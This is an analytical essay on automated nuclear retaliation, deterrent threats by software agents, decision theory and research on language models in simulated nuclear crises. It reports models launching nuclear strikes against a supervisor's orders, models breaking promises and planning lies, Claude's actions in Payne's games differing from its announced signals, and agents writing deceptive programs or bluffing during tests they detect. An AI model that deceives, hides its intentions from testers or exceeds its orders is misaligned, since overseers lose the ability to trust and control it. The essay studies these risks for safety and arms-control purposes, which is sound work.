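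Horowitz raised two further problems. Developers usually train AI systems on large sets of real examples, but no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so they would have to use simulated attacks. And keeping a person in the system may not help much if that person trusts the machine too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Field describes a study in which pilots had said they would not act on an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they did act on it, and afterwards they remembered evidence that had not existed.

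An automated system might also be hacked. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that a third party might do this to start a war between its enemies, or an enemy might do it to prevent retaliation.

### Fewer attacks, more accidents

The trade-off between credibility and accidents can be put in the terms of the earlier game. Let *q* be the yearly chance of an attack when people control the launch, *p* the lower chance when a machine does, and *e* the yearly chance that the machine launches by mistake. Assume that people would retaliate just as surely as the machine, and that a mistaken launch ends as badly for the defender as an attack that it answers. The machine is then worth having only if

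*e* < *q* − *p*.

An automatic retaliation system has to prevent more attacks than it starts wars. If the yearly risk of attack is 1 in 200 with people in control, and the system would halve it, the system must launch by mistake less than once in 400 years on average. If a strong submarine force has reduced the risk to 1 in 2,000, even a system that prevented every attack would have to average more than 2,000 years between mistakes.

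The condition is stricter if people might not retaliate after an attack, because the machine also adds the loss Y when a human defender would have held back.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, but the inequality explains why Horowitz expects a state's confidence in its second strike to matter so much. A state that is sure its forces will survive gains little from automation and takes on a new risk. A weaker state that fears losing its leaders and weapons in one strike has more to gain, but may also be least able to test such a system properly. Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, took Dead Hand as a sign of how paranoid the Soviet high command had become in its last years.

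The case for automatic launch is therefore weak for states like the United States. Their submarines already make retaliation possible, and the doubt about whether anyone would order it probably isn't large enough to tempt an attacker. Automatic launch would also remove the chance for someone like Stanislav Petrov to recognize a false alarm.

### Government promises of human control

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France set out a shared position on human control in a 2022 working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz describes all four countries as committed to not integrating AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons.

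Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. It is also the country with the clearest history of partial automation.

The American understanding with China is informal. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz call for a legally binding ban on automated launch that would include more nuclear states, with each signatory writing the ban into its own law. They concede that compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify, but think states would face greater consequences for breaking a public commitment. They also suggest that governments threaten sanctions against any state caught building an automated launch system, and that nuclear states strengthen their second-strike forces so that they feel less need for one.

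A ban on automated launch would still allow AI in early warning. A president could still make the final decision, but with only a few minutes to do so and an assessment that no officer had checked. Horowitz therefore suggests that rival states also discuss agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems, like the one Petrov was monitoring in 1983.

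## Deterrent threats made by artificial agents

Perimeter automated one judgment, that the Soviet leaders were dead. A software agent could take over the defender's whole role, from making the threat to choosing the response. The threat need not involve weapons. Suppose a company's purchasing software warns a supplier that it will cancel their contract if the supplier raises its prices mid-contract, although cancelling would cost the company more than paying the higher prices. If the supplier raises them anyway, the software faces the same choice as the defender in the earlier game.

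An artificial agent may fit the deterrence game better than any government does. The other side may be able to inspect the agent's code, and its designers can fix its response in advance. Both make its threat easier to believe. But the agent may also reconsider after the attack and find no reason to retaliate, and it need not have a desire for revenge that would make it retaliate anyway.

### Inspection and bluffing

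Kavka's moral paradox requires an attacker who would see through a bluff, and he doubted that many real attackers would. But an attacker that can read a software agent's code can look up what the agent will do, so this condition could be common among programs.

The moral paradox also arises only if the retaliation would harm innocent people, so it does not apply to the purchasing agent. The puzzle about rationality arises whenever carrying out the threat would leave the agent worse off.

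Letting an attacker read a defender's code helps the defender only if it would retaliate. An attacker with X at 9 is deterred by any chance of retaliation above 10 percent, so it holds back if it cannot read the code and estimates the chance at 20 percent. Once it can read the code, its estimate becomes either 100 percent or zero, and it strikes if the estimate is zero. Existential deterrence depends on uncertainty, so an agent that would not retaliate can rely on it only while attackers cannot read its code.

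Many real cases will involve partial transparency. A company might, for example, let outsiders put questions to a model without showing them its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models partial transparency by giving each program a belief that assigns a probability to each opponent program it might be facing.

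They tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. More cooperation also emerged when successful programs spread through a population. Neither player in that game threatens a second strike that would leave them worse off, so the result bears only indirectly on deterrence.

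### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a combination of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different program. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), such games can model AI agents, institutions with transparent rules and contracts written as software.

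The simplest example is CliqueBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate. If one player switches to a different program, CliqueBot defects against it, so neither player has a reason to switch.

The same idea works in the attacker-defender game. Suppose the attacker submits a conditional program, which checks how the defender's program responds to an attack. If the response is to retaliate, the conditional program holds back, and otherwise it strikes. The attacker could also submit a program that always strikes. With X at 9, the payoffs are:

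| Attacker's program | Defender's program | Attacker gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Retaliate if attacked | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | Do nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Always strike | Retaliate if attacked | −9 | −Y |
| Always strike | Do nothing | 1 | 0 |

The peaceful combination in the top row is a program equilibrium. The attacker would get −9 if it switched to striking. The defender would get 0 if it switched to doing nothing, because the attacker's program would detect the change and strike. In the original game, the defender had no such reason to plan on retaliating. Since the defender's program makes the final move, the defender cannot later abandon the plan.

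But the bottom row is also an equilibrium, because against a program that always strikes, the defender does best by doing nothing, and the attacker already has the most it can get. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents. Each side in this game can secure 0, the attacker by holding back and the defender by doing nothing. Both peace and an unpunished attack meet Tennenholtz's condition, so readable code makes deterrence possible but does not guarantee it.

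Programs like CliqueBot are also fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two of them will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A more robust program, DupocBot, searches for a proof of limited length that its opponent will cooperate, and defects unless it finds one. Critch and his co-authors proved in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if they search long enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

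A deterrent threat can avoid this circularity because the defender's response need not depend on the attacker's code. The attacker only has to read one instruction in the defender's program, or run the program on a simulated attack and see what it does.

### What inspection can miss

An instruction such as "retaliate if attacked" is easy to find in a short program, but a large neural network contains no such line. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters, which infer what an opponent's code will do without a formal proof.

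Language models are fairly good at predicting a program's behavior from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 percent of the time with every name in the code scrambled. The models did significantly worse on programs that make random choices. Newer models would probably score higher.

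A bluff can still deter an attacker whose model predicts the defender's response with 88 percent accuracy. Suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance of retaliation, and its model, which is wrong 12 percent of the time in either direction, predicts that the defender will do nothing. The attacker should still put the chance of retaliation at 12 percent, which is enough to deter it if X is 9. At 99 percent accuracy, the chance falls to 1 percent and the attacker strikes. Kavka's condition therefore requires very accurate inspection when retaliation would be very destructive.

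The code may also be written to mislead. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten rounds of play. Before writing each new program, an agent read its opponent's previous one. Only agents instructed to deceive used feints, and they did not substantially outperform their opponents. This result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one model and two simple games.

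An attacker that cannot read a network can still test it with fake attacks, but this works only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real attack. Cooper and colleagues design their programs so that a simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation. A learned agent, however, may detect clues that its testers overlooked. If it retaliates in every test but would do nothing in a real attack, its bluff succeeds and the attacker learns nothing from the tests.

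### Fixed responses and second thoughts

Designers can avoid the problem of will by giving the agent no decision to make. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes binding oneself as turning one's future self into an automaton that executes the plan without deciding anything. A fixed instruction to retaliate binds a program in this way. It is a commitment in the strict sense, and nobody has to show that retaliating would be rational when the time comes.

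The attacker still has to consider that the agent's owners may be able to switch it off. After an attack, they would have the same reason to do so that a human defender has not to retaliate. If they have an 80 percent chance of stopping the agent in time, the remaining 20 percent chance of retaliation deters an attacker with X at 9. If they have a 95 percent chance, the chance of retaliation is only 5 percent, and the same attacker strikes.

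An agent that makes its own decisions has a harder time deterring attacks. After an attack it has the same reason to do nothing as Vorobej's rational defender, and it may lack the anger that Kroon relied on. In a software agent, V, the value placed on revenge, is zero unless the designers or the training instill something like it, so even a Y of 0.05 is enough to stop the agent from retaliating. Changing the agent's values to make it want to retaliate is a form of the self-corruption that Kavka discussed. An attacker that knows the agent is calm also loses one of its best reasons for caution, the fear that someone might fire in a rage.

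Research on language models gives some idea of how well agents keep their word when they could gain by breaking it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested models in one-shot games in which every player publicly announces a move before choosing one. The payoffs were fully specified, so the researchers could list every opportunity to gain by breaking a promise. They found that frontier models readily broke promises out of self-interest.

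A broken promise could be a lie from the start or a later change of mind. *When Agents Lie* (2026) uses repeated games with a private planning stage to identify lies that a model planned before making its promise. The distinction also matters for threats. Good inspection might reveal beforehand that an agent is bluffing and never meant to retaliate, but if the agent did mean to retaliate and later changed its mind, there was no bluff to detect when it made the threat.

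Other promises fail because the agent has no means of keeping them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents whose replies rely on abilities their deployment does not give them. A purchasing agent might likewise threaten to cancel a contract without access to the cancellation system. The attacker should therefore check whether the agent can carry out its threat, as well as whether it is likely to.

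None of these experiments tested a threat of retaliation that would leave the threatener worse off, or a response that the designers had fixed in advance, but they suggest that a language model's announcement alone is weak evidence of what it will do. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), threats deterred mainly when the threatener had already shown that it would follow through.

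### Choosing a whole policy

Designers might prefer an agent that retaliates because it reasons that it should. Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, an agent chooses the act with the best effects from now on, so it does not retaliate after an attack. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that the agent instead treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. If someone has accurately predicted the decision, a different output would also have meant a different prediction.

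A puzzle from Derek Parfit illustrates this. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. A woman who follows causal decision theory knows she will see no point in paying once she is safe, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her to die. A woman who follows functional decision theory would pay, so she can promise honestly and gets the ride.

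But she pays after her policy has succeeded, whereas a defender retaliates after its policy has failed. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced what became known as updateless decision theory, contains a closer parallel. An AI has $100, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the AI can hand over the $100 or keep it. If it lands tails, a reliable predictor gives the AI $10,000, but only if the AI would have handed over the money on heads. An AI that has seen heads gains nothing by paying. But a policy of paying leaves it with an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100, so under Dai's theory it should pay.

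McAllister (2011) gives a formal version of the theory. Before receiving any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one. When an input arrives, the agent returns the output that the mapping prescribes, without recalculating.

For the defender, the input that matters is an attack. As before, let *q* be the chance of an attack if its policy is to do nothing and *p* the chance if its policy is to retaliate. The agent adopts the policy of retaliating when

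*q* > *p*(1 + Y).

The same inequality determined whether a threat was worth making. In the earlier example, with *q* at 0.30, *p* at 0.10 and Y at 0.5, the agent adopts the policy and retaliates if an attack comes, even though doing nothing would then be better for it. If Y is 9, the policy is worth nothing, and the agent does not adopt it.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same test to blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who always pays loses $1,000 every time. A victim who always refuses loses $900 on average if the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09 percent of the time. Under functional decision theory, the victim should therefore refuse, even after receiving the blackmail letter.

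In units of $1,000, this is the defender's problem with *q* equal to 1 and Y equal to 999. Refusing is the better policy if *p* is below one in a thousand. A defender that retaliates and a victim that refuses to pay both accept a loss that can no longer help them, because a policy of accepting it makes the other side less likely to act in the first place.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) traces the idea of choosing policies to Gauthier's 1994 article. Gauthier no longer defended apocalyptic threats in that article, and the paper's reasoning is closer to his 1984 position, which did defend them.

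### The agent has already lost

William MacAskill objects that functional decision theory recommends pointless sacrifices. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each option will bring should choose the option with the highest payoff. The principle therefore forbids a defender from retaliating if it is certain it has been attacked.

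MacAskill's example involves two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and taking the empty right box costs $100. Long ago, a predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because a simulation of you had chosen the right one. Functional decision theory tells you to take the left box, because someone who would take it almost never finds a bomb there. MacAskill finds this absurd, since you can see the bomb.

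Supporters of the theory reply that the victim is like a gambler who lost a bet at excellent odds, and that losing does not show the bet was a mistake. But the gambler has nothing left to decide, while the victim can still avoid a further loss. The reply explains why the policy was good, which MacAskill need not deny, but not why the victim should follow it now.

Philosophers have mostly sided with MacAskill. According to the blog essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, no academic decision theorists accept the theory. The dispute matters less to someone designing an agent, because designers choose before any attack and so compare policies whichever theory they accept. They could agree with MacAskill that retaliating would be irrational and still build an agent that would retaliate, much as Lewis approved of intending to retaliate but condemned doing it.

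MacAskill's other objections are more of a problem for designers. Functional decision theory needs to distinguish predictions that depend on the agent's decision procedure from those that are only correlated with it. A predictor might guess your choice from whether you are Scottish or English, without modelling how you think. An attacker might likewise predict a defender's response from the record of the company that built it. On MacAskill's reading, the theory would count that as mere correlation, so the defender should do nothing. An agent that retaliates only against attackers whose predictions depended on its decision procedure is hard to rely on, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no complete account of this dependence.

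### Inside the attacker's prediction

Another defense of retaliation does not require a new decision theory. If the attacker predicts the defender's choice by simulating the defender in detail, the simulated defender also seems to see an attack. An agent that sees an attack may therefore be the simulation, and its choice may determine whether the real attack happens.

Let *c* be the agent's probability that it is in the simulation. Suppose that the attacker strikes only if the simulated defender does nothing, and that the real defender would do nothing if attacked. If the agent is in the simulation, retaliating prevents the attack and raises the real defender's payoff by 1. If the agent is real, retaliating lowers its payoff by Y. It should retaliate if *c* is greater than (1 − *c*)Y, that is, if *c* is greater than Y/(1 + Y).

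| Further loss from retaliating (Y) | Chance of being simulated must be |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | above about 5 percent |
| 0.5 | above about 33 percent |
| 9 | above 90 percent |

This reply to MacAskill's principle depends on the agent being uncertain whether it is simulated. It works only if the agent cares about what happens to the real defender. A simulated agent that cared only about itself would have no reason to retaliate, since it would stop existing either way. People may well be selfish in this way, but designers can give a software agent goals about its company or country instead.

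The argument also works only if the attacker runs simulations. An attacker that instead reads the defender's code, proves a theorem about it or looks up the defender's record creates no simulated defender. Detailed evidence that an attacker could hardly have invented, such as reports from thousands of independent sensors, should also convince the defender that the attack is real. The defender is therefore likely to have the least doubt about whether an attack is real when the attack is large and unmistakable, which is when deterrence most depends on that doubt.

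### Racing to commit

Attackers can use functional decision theory too. An attacker with a policy of ignoring threats may regard the defender's threat as a kind of blackmail. In the table of programs, this is the attacker that always strikes. A defender that reads this program before committing itself does best by doing nothing.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents have an incentive to commit as early as possible. He is concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care about past wrongs. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Committing "first" means locking in a policy before learning about the other side's policy, even if the other side committed earlier in time. An agent can therefore commit first by refusing to learn about the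 other side's policy.

If both sides commit without looking at what the other has done, they may end up in the third row of the table, where the attacker gets −9 and the defender gets −Y. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely. They differ slightly on what counts as a fair demand, and when they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war. He was not certain the problem would be serious, but noted that software can make drastic commitments far more easily than people can.

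Yudkowsky replied that a sensible agent would not reward anyone for committing first. Suppose two players must agree on how to divide $10, and the first insists on $6 when the second thinks $5 is fair. The second player can accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The first player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than asking for the fair share.

A defender can use the same method. If it retaliates with a probability just above 10 percent, even against an attacker committed to striking, the attacker gains nothing from that commitment when X is 9. If an attacker strikes anyway, the defender loses about 0.1Y on average. Dai doubted that Yudkowsky's reasoning could be turned into a general theory, and said he had made little progress on the problem since 2009.

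*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that a superintelligent AI could avoid a commitment race by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

Some attackers ignore threats without any such strategy. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of language-model agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and the agent reasoned that being reported was more conflict, which was its goal. If an attacker does not count punishment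 as a loss, X is not positive, and even certain retaliation will not deter it.

### False alarms

A fixed response makes no distinction between an attack and a convincing false alarm. Let *e* be the chance of a false alarm that triggers retaliation, and assume the result is as bad for the defender as an attack that it answers. The policy of retaliating is then better than doing nothing only if

*q* > (*p* + *e*)(1 + Y).

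With *q* at 0.30, *p* at 0.10 and Y at 0.5, *e* must be below 0.10. If *e* is 0.15, the policy is worth 0.625, and the defender would do better with no threat.

Making the agent's code public adds to the danger. An attacker can see which provocations fall short of the trigger and use a series of them to gain ground gradually, an approach known as salami tactics. A third party can see what it would have to fake to start a fight between two others. Computer viruses are often harder to trace to their source than missiles, so an agent that guards a computer network might also retaliate against the wrong target.

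Designers could let the agent check its evidence before acting, but the check should cover only whether an attack happened and who was responsible. If the agent is also allowed to consider whether retaliation is still worthwhile, it will conclude that it is not. An attacker can try to exploit even the limited check by obscuring the evidence until the agent is no longer sure enough to respond.

### A random draw that both sides can check

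Schelling's fractional threats, which are threats to retaliate with a stated probability, suit software better than governments. A president who announces a one-in-nine chance of retaliation has no convincing way to carry out the threat at those odds, whereas a program can draw a random number and act on it, and the attacker can read the program's rule beforehand.

Cooper and colleagues study games in which all the programs read the same random sequence. A defender could use such a sequence as follows:

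1. The defender publishes a program that will retaliate if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.11.
2. If an attack comes, the program takes the first number that the shared source produces afterwards.
3. It retaliates if the number is below 0.11 and otherwise does nothing.
4. Anyone can compare the number with the rule and see whether the program followed it.

The number must not exist before the attack, or at least the attacker must not know it. Otherwise the attacker could wait for a number above 0.11 and strike safely.

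If there is no neutral source, the two sides can create the number together. Each picks a secret random number in advance and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which hides the number but would expose any later change. After an attack, both sides reveal their numbers, and the program adds them and keeps the part after the decimal point. Neither side can control the result as long as each number stays secret until then. The defender's program has to reveal its number automatically, and it should retaliate if the attacker refuses to reveal its own.

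In the earlier example of a fractional threat, with X at 9 and Y at 20, a probability of 0.11 makes the threat worth 0.36. The draw also reduces the harm from false alarms, because only 11 percent of them lead to retaliation. If an attacker strikes and the draw comes out against retaliation, everyone can see that the defender followed its rule, so the next attacker has no reason to think the threat was a bluff.

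All of this depends on the agent being unable to draw again. After an attack, it has a reason to reject any number below 0.11 and redraw. With a single redraw, the chance of retaliation falls to 0.11 × 0.11, or about 1.2 percent, far below the 10 percent needed to deter. An attacker that discovers this will strike. The defender's expected payoff is then about −0.24, worse than if it had made no threat.

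An agent that follows updateless decision theory would not want to redraw, since its policy already specifies what to do for each number. For any other agent, the designers have to remove the option to redraw. They could have a separate program control the retaliation, using only the first number drawn after an attack and taking no instructions from the agent.

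## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Although designers can fix an agent's response to an attack in advance, an ordinary language model has no fixed response. Researchers have therefore put such models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they do. These experiments mostly measure how readily the models attack or threaten, and provide much less evidence about retaliation.

### Earlier war games

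In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran a simulation in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as leaders of rival nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, Xu and colleagues found cases of models launching nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's orders.

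Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. But the game had no nuclear options, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### The rules of Payne's game

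Kenneth Payne of King's College London (not the Payne who wrote with Gray) published *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026. In its simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies have since released newer models.

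In each turn, a model went through four steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its own judgment and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced publicly what it intended to do.
4. It privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could see an attack before choosing its own move for that turn. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher. This risk of going further than intended is much like Schelling's curved slope. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

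The models chose their actions from a list of 30 options adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. Payne gave each option a number but showed the models only the descriptions.

| Part of the ladder | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions (8 options) | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender; a symbolic gesture |
| Status quo (1) | 0 | All forces return to where they started |
| Conventional pressure (11) | 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest; sanctions; all-out conventional war |
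| Nuclear threshold (5) | 125 to 450 | Nuclear signalling (125); a tactical strike on a military target (450) |
| Nuclear campaign (4) | 575 to 950 | A strike on a homeland base (575); a threat against major cities (850) |
| Strategic nuclear war (1) | 1000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

The scoring favoured escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a five-point lead won the game outright. A threat against cities gained little territory unless either side had already used a nuclear weapon. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

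### How far the models went

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and the level of strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. The first figure includes every game with an action valued at 450 or more. Two of the actions in that range, at 850 and 950, are threats, so the share of games in which a side fired at a target may be somewhat lower.

Rates per game also look more alarming than rates per decision. The games averaged about 16 turns. A side that used a nuclear weapon in only 5 percent of its turns would use at least one in about 56 percent of games of that length.

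All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of a scenario with instructions that the side striking first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing actions at 725 and 950 on the escalation ladder. Claude threatened cities in 64 percent of its games but never attacked them.

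No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Payne found this puzzling and somewhat alarming. The rules make it less surprising, because a side that conceded would usually lose territory. Several scenarios also warned that backing down would be disastrous, and one told the leader that "all options must be considered".

### Signals and reputations

One of Payne's two measures of credibility was how often a model's action fell within 50 points of the announcement before it. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent.

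He also had the models rate each other on whether their recent signals matched their actions and on their resolve, meaning whether they followed through on their threats and stated aims.

| Model | Actions that matched signals | Opponents rated its signals highly credible | Opponents rated its resolve highly credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 52% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 51% | 46% |
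| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 26% |

The 50-point test is much stricter at the top of the ladder than at the bottom. A model could announce a diplomatic protest (3), send troops over the border (50) and still pass, but it would fail if it announced several tactical strikes (725) and went one step further (850). This may partly explain why Claude seemed honest when little was at stake. It matched its signals in 84 percent of low-level actions, but exceeded them in 70 percent of mid-level actions and 60 percent of high-level ones. Some of the deception was still clear. In one game, Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but then threatened the enemy's cities.

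In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. Its opponents found it credible, so they expected it to hold back. It also made 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, and often did less than it had threatened. In the terms of the earlier game, its opponents put the probability of retaliation so low that even a large arsenal did not deter them.

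GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its typical peak on the ladder rose from 175 to 900, and it won six of the eight games. In one game it held back for most of 18 turns, then on turn 19 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive.

GPT-5.2 was mild when a tough reputation would have helped it and aggressive when the game was nearly over. If it had been protecting its reputation, it should have done the opposite, because a reputation is useless on the last turn. The prospect of certain defeat is a more likely explanation. But the scenarios with deadlines also described graver dangers, and Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the dangers.

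Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. On this view, the training sets a high threshold for violence, but enough pressure can push the model past it. He had no access to OpenAI's training data and could not test the idea.

### Did the threats deter?

Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the models' 268 nuclear-level actions that left the opponent another turn to respond. For actions at the level of tactical use or above, *AI Arms and Influence* gives a rate of 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. Payne also counted 285 explicit conditional threats, of which 27 percent led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn. He concluded that nuclear threats rarely deterred.

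Payne counted a threat as successful only if the opponent stepped down, but an opponent that stayed where it was may also have been deterred. His figures are therefore better evidence about the harder task of making an opponent stop than about deterrence. One success in four may not be low for that task, depending on how often opponents stepped down when nobody had made a nuclear move.

Payne's claim that credibility on both sides sped up conflict is also weak. It relies on one game Claude played against itself, in which each side rated the other highly credible. That game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. But GPT-5.2 also rated itself highly credible as an opponent, and its game against itself lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two games also used different scenarios.

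### What a game between machines can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, praised Payne's design but objected to how others had interpreted his results. People run war games to study human judgment under pressure, and they question the players afterwards to learn how they reached their decisions. A game between language models produces data about the models, so Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to treat it as a substitute for a game with people.

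They were not surprised that the models escalated. The published literature on nuclear strategy has much more on threats and resolve than on ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and tend to discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would therefore learn a distorted picture.

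This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because all three models presumably learned from much of the same literature and still behaved very differently in the same scenarios. Panda and Reddie also misread Payne's hypothesis about human feedback as an explanation for escalation, when Payne used it to explain GPT-5.2's restraint.

In the paper, Payne had already accepted part of their argument. He wrote that simulations can help strategists only after researchers have checked where models reason like people and where they do not. He also answered the concern that Cold War roles had shaped the results, noting that the models kept their distinctive styles when they swapped sides.

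That answer is only partly convincing. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. When a model in that role wrote that its unpredictability was a strategic asset, it may just have been following those instructions. Gemini made this claim most often, but Claude also made it.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wanted to know how models might influence the advice officials receive. They count seven nuclear states, including Russia, that have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz, however, say Russia has made no such pledge.

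Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Seventy-six are about escalation, and 25 each are about arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

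In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. None of them is treated as the right answer. The main score is the share of responses recommending either nuclear option, with every scenario weighted equally. The options appear in a random order each time, because models can be biased towards certain positions in a list.

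The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

The nuclear share depended more on which country the model advised than on the added pressure. Averaged over all models, it was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and just under 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that these differences are not necessarily bias, since Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The added pressure consisted of sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. It increased the share significantly for only three models, by at most 8 percentage points.

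The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the prompts a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An attacker that ran a copy of such a model once to predict its response could easily get the wrong answer.

### One model, very different answers

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests nine models on a single decision. In the scenario, only the model's country has nuclear weapons, retaliation is impossible, and launching wins the game immediately. The prompt tells the model that its leaders expect it to win, and does not mention civilians or ethics.

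Some models launched much more often in one language than in another. When its country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test with an English prompt, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when instructed to reason in English and in 37 percent when instructed to reason in Japanese.

GPT-5.2 appears in all three studies, and its willingness to use nuclear weapons depended almost entirely on the setting.

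| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | Its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, with five options | Nuclear use in under 0.01% of answers |
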